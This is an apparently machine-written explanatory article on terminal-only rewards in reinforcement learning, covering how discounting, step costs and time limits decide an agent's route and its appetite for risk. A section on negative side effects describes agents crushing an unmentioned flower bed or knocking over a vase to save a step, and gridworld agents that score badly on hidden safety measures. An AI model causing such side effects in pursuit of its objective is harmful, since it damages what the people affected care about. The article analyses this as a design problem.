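# Terminal-Only Rewards in Reinforcement Learning: How Discounting, Step Costs and Time Limits Choose the Path

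## What a reward at the end leaves open

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical rewards. Designers often give a reward only on completion, such as when a robot reaches a door, a program wins a game or a language model's final answer is correct. This kind of reward defines success but not the route to it. Other parts of the set-up determine the route, mostly rules about time that the designer may have chosen for different reasons.

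### States, actions, policies and return

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the learner and decision maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. At each step the agent observes a state, such as a robot's square on a grid, and picks an action. The environment then returns a single number, called the reward, and a new state, sometimes partly by chance. If the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. A policy gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

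The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards in one episode, each weighted by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γ^(T−1)R_T

Here R₁ is the reward on the first step and T is the last step. The formula follows the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which leaves the next reward undiscounted. Because the return depends partly on chance, an optimal policy is one that gives the highest expected, or average, return.

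A terminal-only reward is zero at every step except the one that completes the task. With a goal reward of 1, all terms but the last vanish, and reaching the goal on step T is worth γ^(T−1). At γ = 0.99 a goal on the first step is worth 1, on the tenth about 0.91 and on the hundredth about 0.37. At γ = 1 all three are worth the same. (Some authors discount the first step too. That multiplies every return by the same γ and changes no comparison.)

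The discount factor is one of three time settings, along with the step cost and the time limit. A step cost adds a fixed negative reward, −c, at every step, including the last. Without discounting, reaching the goal on step T then gives a total reward of 1 − cT. The step cost makes rewards before the goal non-zero, but it is the same everywhere, so it indicates elapsed time and not direction. A time limit ends the episode after a set number of steps, so the agent gets no reward for a goal it would have reached later.

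Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, point out that with a finite number of steps, the best action generally depends on how many remain. Their example is a basketball shot from beyond half court, which makes sense only in the final seconds. A time limit has this effect, while discounting and step costs do not. An agent that cannot observe how much time is left cannot follow a policy that depends on it.

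### A safe route and an icy bridge

One small task will serve for the theory. An agent stands at a start and earns 1 for reaching a goal, and zero for everything else. It has these options:

- a safe route, which reaches the goal in 12 steps for certain;
- an icy bridge, which reaches the goal in 4 steps with probability 0.9 and otherwise drops the agent into a pit on step 4;
- waiting for a step where it stands, as often as it likes;
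- jumping into the pit, which takes one step.

The pit is a trap, a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. Falling in ends the episode in one version of the task, while in another the episode continues with the agent at the bottom. This difference starts to matter once each step carries a penalty.

Control theorists have long studied tasks of this kind. In *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) study how to reach a target set before a "cemetery" set. Applications include avoiding aircraft collisions and financial ruin. They write the problem as an undiscounted total reward and prove that, under technical conditions, a fixed, deterministic policy achieves the highest possible probability of success. One condition is that every policy in the class they consider reaches the target or the cemetery in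 finitely many steps. The option to wait breaks this condition because an agent could wait forever.

Nothing in the list says what a step is worth. Whoever sets γ decides that, and people disagree about what the number means.

### Discounting as a chance of stopping

Suppose that after every step the process stops for good with probability 1 − γ. The agent then receives a reward on step T only if the process survives T − 1 chances of stopping, which happens with probability γ^(T−1). This is exactly the reward's weight in the return. *Why wait?* (2026), a comparison of timing decisions in biology, economics and machine learning, therefore describes 1 − γ as a termination hazard, as in life-history theory. At γ = 0.99, the average run lasts 100 steps.

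Dewanto and Gallagher accept this reading when something outside the agent's control can end the run, such as a person switching off the robot, an engine failing in bad weather, or an animal dying. They caution that this hazard is the same in every state and for every action, so γ is inaccurate for a world where some places are more dangerous than others. The icy bridge is one of those more dangerous places, so its risk belongs in the bridge's own transition probabilities. Anyone who discounts in the running example assumes a second danger, which is the same at every step on both the safe route and the bridge.

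*Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (2025) uses the same reading to argue for dropping the discount. Adding a sink state that the process enters from every state with probability 1 − γ turns the discounted problem into an undiscounted one. The undiscounted criterion is therefore more general, and it suits someone who only wants to know the probability of eventually reaching a goal.

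How much discounting matters depends on when the reward arrives. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which trains agents on terminal rewards with γ at 0.99 or 1, separates two cases. If the reward always comes at the same final step, discounting scales every policy's return by the same factor, so their ranking does not change. If the episode ends on success or failure, the discounted return understates the probability of success and favours earlier success. Setting γ = 1 removes this bias. The running example is the second case.

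### Discounting as a preference for sooner

Economists treat the discount factor as a property of the person choosing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this idea to Koopmans, who in 1960 derived the factor from conditions on preferences. One is stationarity: only the delay between rewards matters, not the calendar date. Another is impatience, a preference for the earlier of two otherwise equal rewards. The conditions yield a single factor strictly between 0 and 1. Dewanto and Gallagher interpret (1 − γ)/γ as an interest rate, so γ = 0.95 corresponds to about 5.3 per cent a step.

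A strong argument for exponential discounting, noted in *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), is that the relative weight of two dates a fixed distance apart stays the same no matter when the agent compares them. Under other forms of discounting, an agent can plan to wait for a later reward, then switch to an earlier one as it comes near. A stationary policy, which uses the same rule at every step, cannot reproduce these reversals. The paper still argues that a single number is too narrow to describe how real agents weigh time and risk.

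Pitis (2019) makes the most thorough objection in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, where he asks what rational preferences over futures must look like and whether they imply a fixed γ. He starts from seven axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility. The other three require that the agent ignore differences between policies that could never show up in behaviour, that its plans before an action agree with its preferences after it, and that the far future eventually stop mattering. From these he derives the familiar recursion, a reward now plus a weighted value of what comes next, but the weight may vary with the state and the action. It may even exceed 1 in places, as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

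In Pitis's counterexample, a walker follows a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50. The walker can jump down a level but never climb back, and itineraries that mix paths have their own utilities. A three-state MDP with γ = 0.9, fitted to the high path and the mixed itineraries, gives the low path −30 and the middle path −20, reversing their order. Pitis shows that no fixed γ below 1 does better.

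However, Pitis also proves that for any γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives the MDP the right optimal policy and the right optimal values. That function may require rewards before the end. Suppose an agent can only walk down a corridor to a goal worth 1, however long the walk. To keep that preference at γ = 0.9, his formula puts a reward of 0.1 on every step before the last and 1 on the last. The discounted sum is 1 for a corridor of any length, but the reward is no longer terminal-only. Pitis also warns that the resulting model can still rank suboptimal policies in the wrong order, which is a problem for any agent that never finds the optimal one.

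### Discounting as a device

Much of the field uses γ because it makes the mathematics easier. In a task that never ends, undiscounted rewards can add up to infinity, which makes it impossible to compare policies. Discounting keeps the sum finite. It also makes the standard algorithms converge. These algorithms repeatedly update their estimates of value, and when γ is below 1, each pass multiplies the gap between any two sets of estimates by at most γ. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) lists this convenience among its reasons for discounting, along with uncertainty about the future and the apparent preference of humans and animals for immediate reward. It allows γ = 1 mainly where the agent is almost sure to reach a terminal state.

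With a terminal-only reward, discounting is not needed to keep the return finite, because the return lies between 0 and 1 at any discount, including none. The remaining reason to discount is that it helps the algorithm.

Dewanto and Gallagher call a discount of this kind artificial because it is part of the solution method, not the task. They think it is sometimes harmless. In any finite MDP, some policy is optimal for every γ between a critical value and 1, a property known as Blackwell optimality, and solving with a discount factor above that value yields such a policy. But the critical value is hard to determine, even with a full model of the task, and it varies between instances of the same task.

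They would rather maximise the average reward per step, which needs no γ. This fails when applied directly to episodes, because once the agent is in a final state that gives no reward, the long-run average is zero for every policy. They therefore send the agent back to the start after each episode and average over the endless repetition. In their experiments on two episodic tasks, learning on the repeated version reached the same performance as learning on the total reward, and did so faster. They take this as a sign that the conversion preserves the optimal policy, but with a terminal-only reward it can change which policies are optimal. For example, two routes that are certain to reach the goal in 5 and 10 steps both have a total reward of 1, but an agent that keeps starting over collects nearly twice as much per step on the shorter one, so the average favours that route even though the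 total reward does not.

In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) criticize the use of discounting in robot planning. They call it "a kind of mathematical hack" and say the discount factor is arbitrary and means little to an engineer, though they allow that discounting may suit financial markets. For robots they prefer "truecost", which adds up time, energy or money in real units, without a discount, until the robot reaches the goal. They also prove that, with discounting, a robot that acts optimally can miss a goal it could have reached.

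In one example, a robot moves along a line of positions from 0 to 5, with the goal at 5, and a step from position x costs x + 1. Walking from 0 to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Pushing against the wall at 0 costs 1 per step forever, so without discounting its total cost is infinite and walking is better. With a discount factor of 0.9, pushing costs 10 in total and walking about 11.4, so the optimal robot stays at the wall. At 0.95, pushing costs 20 and walking about 13.1, so the optimal robot walks to the goal.

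The arithmetic is right, but the example depends on a step cost. Without one, the robot at the wall gets no reward under a terminal-only scheme, and every policy with some chance of reaching the goal has a higher expected return at any γ above zero. The danger Georgiev and colleagues describe arises when a designer combines a discount with a step cost, and their remedy amounts to using a step cost alone.

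### Optimal behaviour and learned behaviour

Everything so far concerns optimal policies, which follow from the task and its time settings. A learning algorithm produces whatever policy it has reached when training stops. Under a terminal-only reward, that policy can be far from optimal, because an agent that never happens to reach the goal receives only zero rewards, whatever the value of γ.

Georgiev and colleagues measured such a gap in grid mazes. They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state and updates its estimates after every move. Step costs were undiscounted, so the objective itself did not cause the gap. In one maze without randomness, no run learned every value correctly within 1,000 episodes when the agent explored on half of its moves or fewer. When it explored on 90% of its moves, all 100 runs succeeded.

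In another maze, 1 per cent of the moves went astray by design. With moderate settings, only 32 per cent of the runs arrived at the right value for the starting state, yet the agent's paths took 28 to 31 steps, as good as those of a planner with a perfect model. With no deliberate exploration, and a learning rate that let each new observation almost overwrite the old estimate, the longest path took 2,205 steps. Every step carried a penalty, but the algorithm had failed to learn that this was a reason to hurry, so somebody watching that run might wrongly conclude that the agent had none.

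The discount affects how well an algorithm learns as well as which policy is optimal. In a grid-navigation task where Dewanto and Gallagher put the critical discount at about 0.83, Q-learning converged more slowly with a higher γ and settled on inferior policies with a lower one. They also cite a theoretical result by Petrik and Scherrer (2008) that when rewards are sparse, a discount below the critical value is likely to improve the algorithm's performance, because the gain from more accurate estimates outweighs the loss from changing the objective. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, notes that the discount would ideally come from the task, but that neural networks generally train more stably with γ below 1, even when the task involves no discounting.

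Researchers usually score a trained agent on its undiscounted return, as Dewanto and Gallagher observe. An agent may therefore be trained with a γ that favours faster routes, even though its evaluation applies no discount. If the agent takes the icy bridge, the cause may be the designer's intended objective, a discount added to stabilise training, or a failure to learn the safe route.

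## Theory when every route succeeds: dawdling, hurrying and shortcuts

Without the icy bridge and the pit, the running example is deterministic. The agent can walk the safe route in 12 steps, wait any number of times, or wander first, and it earns 1 whenever it reaches the goal. How long it takes depends on the time settings and, if those leave a tie, on how the agent breaks it.

### The endless wait

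With γ = 1, no step cost and no time limit, an agent that sets off at once earns 1, and so does an agent that first waits a thousand steps. A policy that waits at the start with probability 0.99 on every step spends 99 steps there on average. It is still optimal because it eventually leaves with probability 1, and only an agent that waits forever earns 0.

The action values do not reflect this difference. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards. Setting off brings 0 now and 1 later, so its value is 1. Waiting brings 0 now and leaves the agent at the start, where it can still earn 1 by acting optimally, so its value is also 1. Both values are correct, but waiting is worth 1 only if the agent leaves later. An agent that picks any highest-valued action may wait, face the same tie on the next step, and wait again, because nothing in its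 rule makes it leave.

Ties of this kind occur in a university exercise, Virginia Tech's *CS 4804 Homework #8* (2003), which asked students to move a chess knight from any square of an empty board to the top right corner. The *CS 4804 Homework 8 Solution Sketches* use a terminal-only reward without a discount, since the puzzle gives no reason to prefer fewer moves. All squares then have the same value, and the resulting policy picks each valid move with equal probability.

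A knight that moves at random eventually reaches the corner, but slowly. In the long run, it visits each square in proportion to the number of moves available there. The corner has 2 of the board's 336 moves, so the knight returns to it every 168 moves on average. Starting one move away, it therefore takes 167 moves on average to get there. According to the solution sketches, the longest trip a knight needs to make between any two squares is six moves. If the program broke ties by a fixed rule instead of at random, the knight might move back and forth between two squares forever, even though every value was correct.

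Ties also cause problems for the methods that compute the values. *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* (2016) works through a case with a single state, where the agent can either stay or move to the terminal state. If staying earns 0 and leaving earns 1, the state's value V has to satisfy V = max(1, V). The correct value is 1, but any number above 1 also satisfies the equation. Value iteration, which starts from a guess and applies the equation repeatedly, reaches 1 from any lower guess but stays at any higher one.

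Policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to the actions that look best under that evaluation. In this example, it can cycle endlessly between leaving and staying. When the policy is to leave, staying looks equally good, so the method may switch to staying. But staying forever is worth 0, so it switches back. The paper says it is not clear how to break the tie.

Researchers usually rule the problem out by assumption. In a stochastic shortest path problem, an agent has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) points out that a policy can stay in a zero-cost loop and never reach the goal. The usual remedy is to assume that every step has at least some minimum cost above zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, allows γ = 1 if the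 process runs for a limited number of steps, or if the agent can reach the goal from any state and every other state yields a negative reward. A terminal-only reward with no time limit meets neither condition.

### When the agent hurries and when it stays away

One formula covers discounts, step costs and bonuses. Suppose the agent gets a reward r on every ordinary step and r_g on the step that reaches the goal, with γ below 1. If it arrives on step T, its return is

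r(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−2)) + γ^(T−1) r_g

An agent that never arrives collects r forever, which adds up to r/(1 − γ). Call this amount Q. The sum in brackets equals (1 − γ^(T−1))/(1 − γ), so the first part of the return is Q(1 − γ^(T−1)), and the whole becomes

return = Q + γ^(T−1) (r_g − Q)

The arrival time T appears only in the factor γ^(T−1), which shrinks as T grows. If r_g is larger than Q, arriving raises the return, and raises it most when the agent arrives as early as possible. If r_g is smaller than Q, arriving lowers the return, so the agent does best never to arrive.

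Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Reward function and initial values*, found the same threshold by working out the value that states approach as their distance from the goal grows. They conclude that r_g must always exceed Q. Their summary table also allows the two to be equal, which looks like a slip, because at equality T drops out of the formula and the agent has no reason to reach the goal.

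The five cases below use γ = 0.99. In the second, the step cost of 0.01 also applies on the last step, which lowers the goal reward to 0.99.

| Reward per ordinary step | Reward on the last step | Return, arriving on step 12 | Return, arriving on step 100 | Return, never arriving (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.370 | 0 |
| −0.01 | 0.99 | 0.782 | −0.264 | −1 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 0.948 | 0.685 | 0.5 |
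| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 1.105 | 1.630 | 2 |

With a terminal-only reward, Q is zero and the agent takes the shortest path. It also takes the shortest path with the step cost, but a late arrival then has a negative return.

Even a bonus of 0.02 a step can keep an agent away from a goal worth 1. A designer might have a good reason to add one, such as rewarding a walking robot for each step it stays upright. Over an endless episode, the bonus adds up to a discounted return of 2, while reaching the goal in 12 steps gives a total of only 1.105, so the agent does better by never arriving. Every way of not arriving earns the same 2, which is why Matignon and colleagues describe the optimal policy as random everywhere except near the goal, which repels the agent.

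The bonus is harmless only while r is below (1 − γ) r_g, and this limit falls as γ rises. At γ = 0.99, an agent with a bonus of 0.005 walks straight to the goal. At γ = 0.999, collecting the same bonus forever is worth 5, while arriving on step 12 is worth about 1.04, so the agent avoids the goal. A designer who raised γ to make the agent more far-sighted would therefore have stopped it from doing the task.

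At γ = 1 the formula no longer applies, because Q would require dividing by zero. The return is then r(T − 1) + r_g, so the sign of r determines how delay affects it. If r is negative, the agent hurries. If r is zero, every finite delay gives the same return. If r is positive, however small, the return grows without limit as the agent delays.

Virginia Tech's homework makes a similar comparison for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs. In the first version, every move gives a reward of −1. The second version is the same except that the last move gives 10. A solution in T moves scores −T in the first version and 11 − T in the second, so both favour the shortest solution. In a third version, the last move gives 10 and all other moves give 0. The Virginia Tech solutions describe the resulting policy as one that may loiter or may move to the goal.

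When every route succeeds and only the end is rewarded, any discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1 makes the shortest path optimal, even a γ of 0.999999. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a more general result for tasks of limited length in which a fixed check at the end awards either 1 or 0. Every Blackwell-optimal policy, meaning one that stays optimal for all γ close enough to 1, has the highest possible chance of success and, among policies with that chance, the shortest average successful run. If every route is certain to succeed, all policies have the same chance of success, so only the condition on length matters.

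A weak discount makes the difference in return between arriving one step sooner or later very small. Arriving on step 12 instead of step 11 lowers the return by 0.009 at γ = 0.99 and by about 0.0001 at γ = 0.9999. An optimal agent takes the faster route in both cases, but a learning algorithm with noisy estimates may miss the smaller difference.

The formula assumes that all ordinary steps earn the same reward. Georgiev and colleagues' robot stayed at a wall when γ was 0.9 only because its steps carried different penalties. If every step carried a penalty of 1, the discounted total would be about 4.1 for walking to the goal and 10 for pushing against the wall, so the robot would walk. With equal penalties this holds at any discount, because the robot at the wall receives every penalty the walking robot does and keeps receiving them after the walking robot would have reached the goal. A designer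 who combines a discount with a uniform step penalty therefore avoids this problem, at least where nothing can go wrong on the way. The problem can arise when the robot can linger somewhere with a small penalty per step instead of taking the heavily penalized steps needed to reach the goal.

### Slack under a time limit

A time limit doesn't reduce the agent's return unless the agent runs out of steps before reaching the goal. If the undiscounted agent has a limit of 20 steps and needs 12 to reach the goal, it can waste 8 without lowering its return, by waiting at the start, pausing halfway or taking a detour.

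The limit stops the agent from waiting forever. For the first 8 steps, waiting and moving still tie at 1. If the agent spends all 8 waiting, 12 steps remain, and one more wait would be worth 0 while moving is still worth 1. An agent that always picks a highest-valued action therefore arrives, though possibly not until step 20. With a limit of 1,000, it would also arrive, but could waste up to 988 steps. Adding a discount prevents this waste, since at γ = 0.99 arriving on step 12 is worth 0.895 and arriving on step 20 only 0.826. A step cost has the same effect.

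All this assumes that the agent can see how much time is left. Suppose it sees only its position. If its policy is deterministic, it does the same thing whenever it is in the same place, so if it waits once, it waits until the episode ends. If its policy is random, each wait uses up slack that it cannot track. An agent that needs 12 moves and flips a fair coin at every step to decide whether to wait or move on will finish within 20 steps only about 25 per cent of the time, though without a time limit it would always finish eventually.

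A hidden limit thus discourages waiting, even though no step carries a penalty. It does not discourage detours, since a fixed 20-step route that never revisits a place still earns 1.

A time limit can also be too tight. With a limit of 11 steps, the safe route earns nothing, so the agent has no reason to take it. If another route takes 11 steps or fewer, it becomes the only one that earns the reward, whatever lies along it.

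### The flower bed

Suppose the agent can reach the goal in 12 steps along a gravel path or in 11 across a flower bed, and the designer never thought about the flowers. With no discount, step cost or time limit, both routes earn 1 and the agent is indifferent. At γ = 0.99, the gravel path is worth 0.895 and the flower bed 0.904, so the agent walks through the flowers. It does the same with a step cost of 0.001 and no discount, which makes the routes worth 0.988 and 0.989. Because the reward includes no penalty for crushing flowers, any discount or step cost, however small, makes the agent take the shorter route. A time limit of 11 steps also sends the agent through the flower bed, while a limit of 12 or more leaves the two routes tied.

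Because the two routes tie, an undiscounted agent may still trample the flowers. It will do so half the time if it picks a route at random, and might do so every time if it follows a fixed rule for breaking ties.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, call this kind of damage "negative side effects". In their example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, they expect it will probably knock over the vase. They argue that an objective that covers one part of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to the rest, so an agent may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage".

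A terminal-only reward does not by itself create that advantage. Elsewhere in the paper, a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Under such a reward, speed helps only when a time setting makes it matter, although the agent may also prefer a destructive route because it is less likely to fail.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. An agent on a small grid earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 on every step, without discounting and with a cap of 100 steps. A box blocks the way. The agent can take a shorter path and push the box down, where it cannot retrieve it, or take a longer path and push the box to the right, where it could still push it back. A score hidden from the agent subtracts 5 from the agent's total reward if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. A detour of up to nine extra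 steps to keep the box out of a corner would therefore improve the hidden score, but every extra step reduces the reward the agent receives.

Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on this task and others like it. With some tuning, both learned to earn the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden scores. The researchers had expected this, since neither algorithm has a mechanism for inferring a goal it cannot observe.

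### What it costs to protect the flowers

If the designer does think of the flowers, a penalty for stepping on them solves the problem. How large it has to be depends on the time setting:

- Without a discount, and with a step cost of 0.01, the bed saves the agent 0.01, so any larger penalty keeps it on the gravel. The size of the goal reward makes no difference.
- At γ = 0.99 and with no step cost, if the agent would reach the flowers on step 6, the penalty has to exceed about 0.0095. This figure grows with the goal reward. If the goal is worth 50, the penalty has to exceed about 0.48.
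- With no discount or step cost and a visible time limit of 20, any penalty above zero is enough, because the agent has steps to spare.

A designer who uses a discount and later raises the goal reward, perhaps to make success stand out in training, therefore also makes the penalty for trampling the flowers less of a deterrent. The time limit avoids this problem and allows the smallest penalty, though the agent may then dawdle on the gravel.

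Georgiev and colleagues find that the size of the goal reward matters in a similar way when a robot repeats its task forever and minimises its average cost per step. They add a bonus for each arrival and prove that the robot keeps to the route with the lowest cost per trip only if the bonus lies within a certain range. Suppose one route takes 10 steps and costs 10, and another takes 5 steps and costs 12. With a bonus of 12, the longer route gains 0.2 per step and the shorter one gains nothing. With a bonus of 20, the longer route gains 1 per step and the shorter one 1.6, so the robot switches to the shorter route despite its higher cost per trip. If the bonus is too small, the robot may circle through low-cost states and never arrive.

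Penalties of this kind require the designer to foresee the damage. Amodei and colleagues accept that a penalty would save the vase, but doubt that anyone can list every object a robot might break in a real room. They therefore consider penalising change in general, but find problems with each version. If the penalty measures how far the environment has moved from its starting state, the agent will also resist changes that other people make, such as a gardener replanting the bed. To avoid this, the penalty could compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but doing nothing is not always harmless, for instance when the agent is carrying something heavy. Leike and colleagues add that such an agent might finish its task and then undo the result, to return the world to the state it would have been in. A penalty on the agent's power to influence its surroundings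 could lead it to destroy a vase so that it no longer has the option of breaking it later.

Even a penalty without these faults would affect the same return as the time setting. If the penalty for crushing flowers were too small, the agent would still cross the bed to save a step.

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, also trace many side effects to the agent's model of the world. They argue that practical models of complex settings inevitably leave things out. If the agent's map shows the flower bed as open ground, the agent cannot apply a penalty for stepping on flowers when it plans, and it will take the 11-step route under any discount or step cost.

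## Theory when a route can fail: how time settings set the appetite for risk

The running example now includes the icy bridge and the pit again, so the agent has to weigh speed against danger. The safe route takes 12 steps and always succeeds, while the bridge takes 4 and drops the agent into the pit one time in ten. With no discount, step cost or time limit, the expected return is the probability of success, the quantity Chatterjee and colleagues maximise, so the safe route is worth 1, the bridge 0.9 and a jump into the pit 0. Discounting, step costs and time limits each give a different value to the eight steps that the bridge saves.

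### The bridge under each setting

With a discount, the safe route is worth γ^11 and the bridge is worth 0.9γ^3. Dividing both by γ^3 gives γ^8 and 0.9, so the bridge is worth more whenever γ is below 0.9^(1/8), or about 0.987.

Now suppose γ = 1, every step costs c, and falling into the pit ends the episode. The safe route is worth 1 − 12c, the bridge 0.9 − 4c and the jump −c. The safe route is best until c reaches 0.0125, where its eight extra steps cancel its 0.1 advantage in expected goal reward. The bridge is best from 0.0125 to 0.3. Above 0.3, jumping into the pit at once is best.

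With a time limit of 12 steps or more, the safe route is still the best choice. With a limit of 4 to 11 steps, only the bridge is short enough to reach the goal in time, and with a shorter limit every policy earns 0.

| Time setting | Safe route | Bridge | Jump | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | safe route |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.895 | 0.873 | 0 | safe route |
| γ = 0.95 | 0.569 | 0.772 | 0 | bridge |
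| step cost 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.86 | −0.01 | safe route |
| step cost 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | bridge |
| step cost 0.4 | −3.8 | −0.7 | −0.4 | jump |
| limit of 20 steps | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | safe route |
| limit of 11 steps | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | bridge |

The discount and the step cost each determine how much risk of failure an agent will accept to save time. If the goal is worth 1, an agent with γ = 0.99 accepts a chance of failure of up to 1 − 0.99^8, or 7.7 per cent, to save eight steps. With a step cost of 0.01 and no discount, it accepts up to 8 per cent, but this limit depends on the goal reward. If the goal is worth 10, the agent with the step cost accepts only 0.8 per cent, because the time it saves is worth the same and the goal it might lose is worth ten times as much. The discounted agent still accepts 7.7 per cent, because the goal reward multiplies the value of both routes.

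A discounted agent will give up only a limited amount of success. If a route of T steps is certain to succeed, the optimal policy succeeds with probability at least γ^(T−1). This is because the certain route's return is γ^(T−1), the optimal policy's return is at least as high, and no policy's discounted return can exceed its probability of success. At γ = 0.99, the guaranteed success rate is 89.5 per cent when the certain route takes 12 steps, but only 37 per cent when it takes 100.

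Under a time limit, the amount of risk worth taking to save time changes during the episode. With a limit of 20 steps, the agent has no reason to risk the bridge. But if it is delayed for nine steps at the start, only 11 remain, and the bridge becomes the only way to succeed. The agent can't switch routes in response unless it can observe how much time is left.

### Why a discount favours gambles

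The bridge combines a faster arrival with a chance of never arriving. In a simpler choice, the agent always arrives and only the timing is uncertain. One route always takes 10 steps. Another takes 2 or 18 steps with equal probability, so it also takes 10 on average.

With a step cost of c and no discount, the total step cost averages 10c on both routes, so the agent is indifferent. At γ = 0.9, the certain route is worth 0.9^9, or 0.387, while the uncertain route is worth the average of 0.9 and 0.167, or 0.533. The agent therefore prefers the uncertain route and values it as highly as a certain arrival on about step 7. It does so because arriving eight steps early gains 0.513, while arriving eight steps late loses only 0.221. At γ = 0.99, the preference almost disappears, with the uncertain route worth 0.916 and the certain route 0.914.

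Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, proved that this preference is built into discounting. He compared two ways of scoring a run. The "goal-reward representation" gives a terminal-only reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The "action-penalty representation" gives −1 for every action, so a run of T actions scores −T. Utility theory describes an agent's attitude to risk with a function that converts a total like −T into a utility, and the agent maximises the average utility. Koenig used the exponential function u(x) = (1/γ)^x, which gives a run of T actions a utility of (1/γ)^(−T) = γ^T. The discounted goal reward for the same run is γ^(T−1), which is 1/γ times as large for any T. Runs that never end score zero both ways. The averages therefore differ by the same factor, so a plan that maximises one also maximises the other.

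That function is convex, meaning its curve bends upwards, so the average of two points on it lies above the curve. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Utility-Based Planning*, explain that a convex utility makes an agent risk-seeking, like a gambler who accepts a higher average cost in return for a wider spread of outcomes. They think this is sometimes sensible, as when a robot is racing others to find a coffee pot and its designers care only whether it wins. If the robot is no faster than its rivals, it should take chances.

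Koenig compares this interpretation with the two older ones, in which the discount stands for interest on savings or for a constant chance of dying. He argues that it suits more agents, since robots seldom earn interest and do not necessarily face a chance of dying at every step. The chance-of-dying reading leads to the same choices, however. At γ = 0.95, an agent on the safe route has to survive 11 imaginary 5 per cent chances of dying, which it does only 57 per cent of the time, so the bridge's real 10 per cent risk looks small by comparison.

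The discount needed to change the plan depends on the gambles available. Koenig's test case is a simulated robot that must build a stack of three blocks in a given pattern of colours. Painting a block takes three minutes and always works. Moving a block takes one minute, but nine times in ten the robot drops a block it is trying to stack. No mistake is permanent. One plan takes exactly six minutes, and another averages 21 minutes but can finish in three with luck. When Koenig's results are converted into a discount per minute, the six-minute plan is best for any γ above about 0.39, the 21-minute plan is best only below about 0.01, and an intermediate plan is best in between. Few designers would choose discounts this strong, so the preference for gambling would rarely affect the plan in this case.

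A time limit can favour either a certain route or a gamble. If one route takes 10 steps and another is equally likely to take 2 or 18, a limit of 10 to 17 steps favours the certain route, which always arrives in time, while the gamble does so half the time. A limit of 2 to 9 steps favours the gamble, because the certain route never arrives in time. Koenig notes that an exponential utility cannot represent such a hard deadline, and gives the example of a robot carrying a conference submission to a parcel stop, where all that matters is whether it arrives before the last collection.

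Reversing the curve to make the agent dislike uncertain delays creates a different problem. Koenig considers an agent whose disutility doubles with every minute and who repeats a one-minute move, which fails with probability p, until it succeeds. If p is one half or more, the possibility of long runs of failures makes the expected utility minus infinity. Such an agent, which Koenig calls "scared", therefore ranks a move that fails 50 per cent of the time equally with one that fails 90 per cent of the time, although the first is obviously better.

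*Decoupling Time and Risk* instead applies a risk measure to the discounted return, so that a designer can set impatience and caution separately. The measure is the entropic risk, −(1/β) log E[e^(−βG)], where G is the discounted return and a larger β gives more weight to bad outcomes. In the paper's example, an agent on a grid chooses among six targets with different delays and rewards. At γ = 0.8, an agent that maximises the average discounted return picks a target that gives 70 or nothing with equal probability. A moderately cautious agent with the same discount picks one that gives 40 or 10, and a more cautious one waits longer for a guaranteed 20. On the icy bridge at γ = 0.95, an agent using this measure switches back to the safe route once β exceeds about 3.3.

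### When the trap does not end the episode

So far, the step cost stopped when the agent fell into the pit. In the other version of the task, the episode continues and the agent incurs the step cost in the pit forever. Without discounting, that total is infinite, so even a one-in-ten chance of falling gives the bridge an infinite expected cost. The safe route has a total cost of 12c, so it is optimal at any step cost above zero, however small.

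For robots near traps such as staircases and steep slopes, arriving matters more than arriving quickly. Koenig and Liu (2000) established the general result for this case in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* and returned to it in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (2002). If some plan is certain to reach the goal, then a plan that minimises undiscounted step costs is also certain to reach it. Discounting removes this guarantee, whether the designer uses step costs or a goal reward.

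Koenig's thesis has a small example of the failure. One plan reaches the goal in one step half the time and otherwise never reaches it. Another always reaches it, at a cost of 3. With the utility function 2^x, which corresponds to γ = 0.5, the unreliable plan is worth 0.5 × 2^(−1), or 0.25, and the reliable one is worth 2^(−3), or 0.125. An agent that maximises this utility therefore picks the plan that leaves it stranded half the time. The reliable plan has the lower average cost, because a stranded agent's costs never stop.

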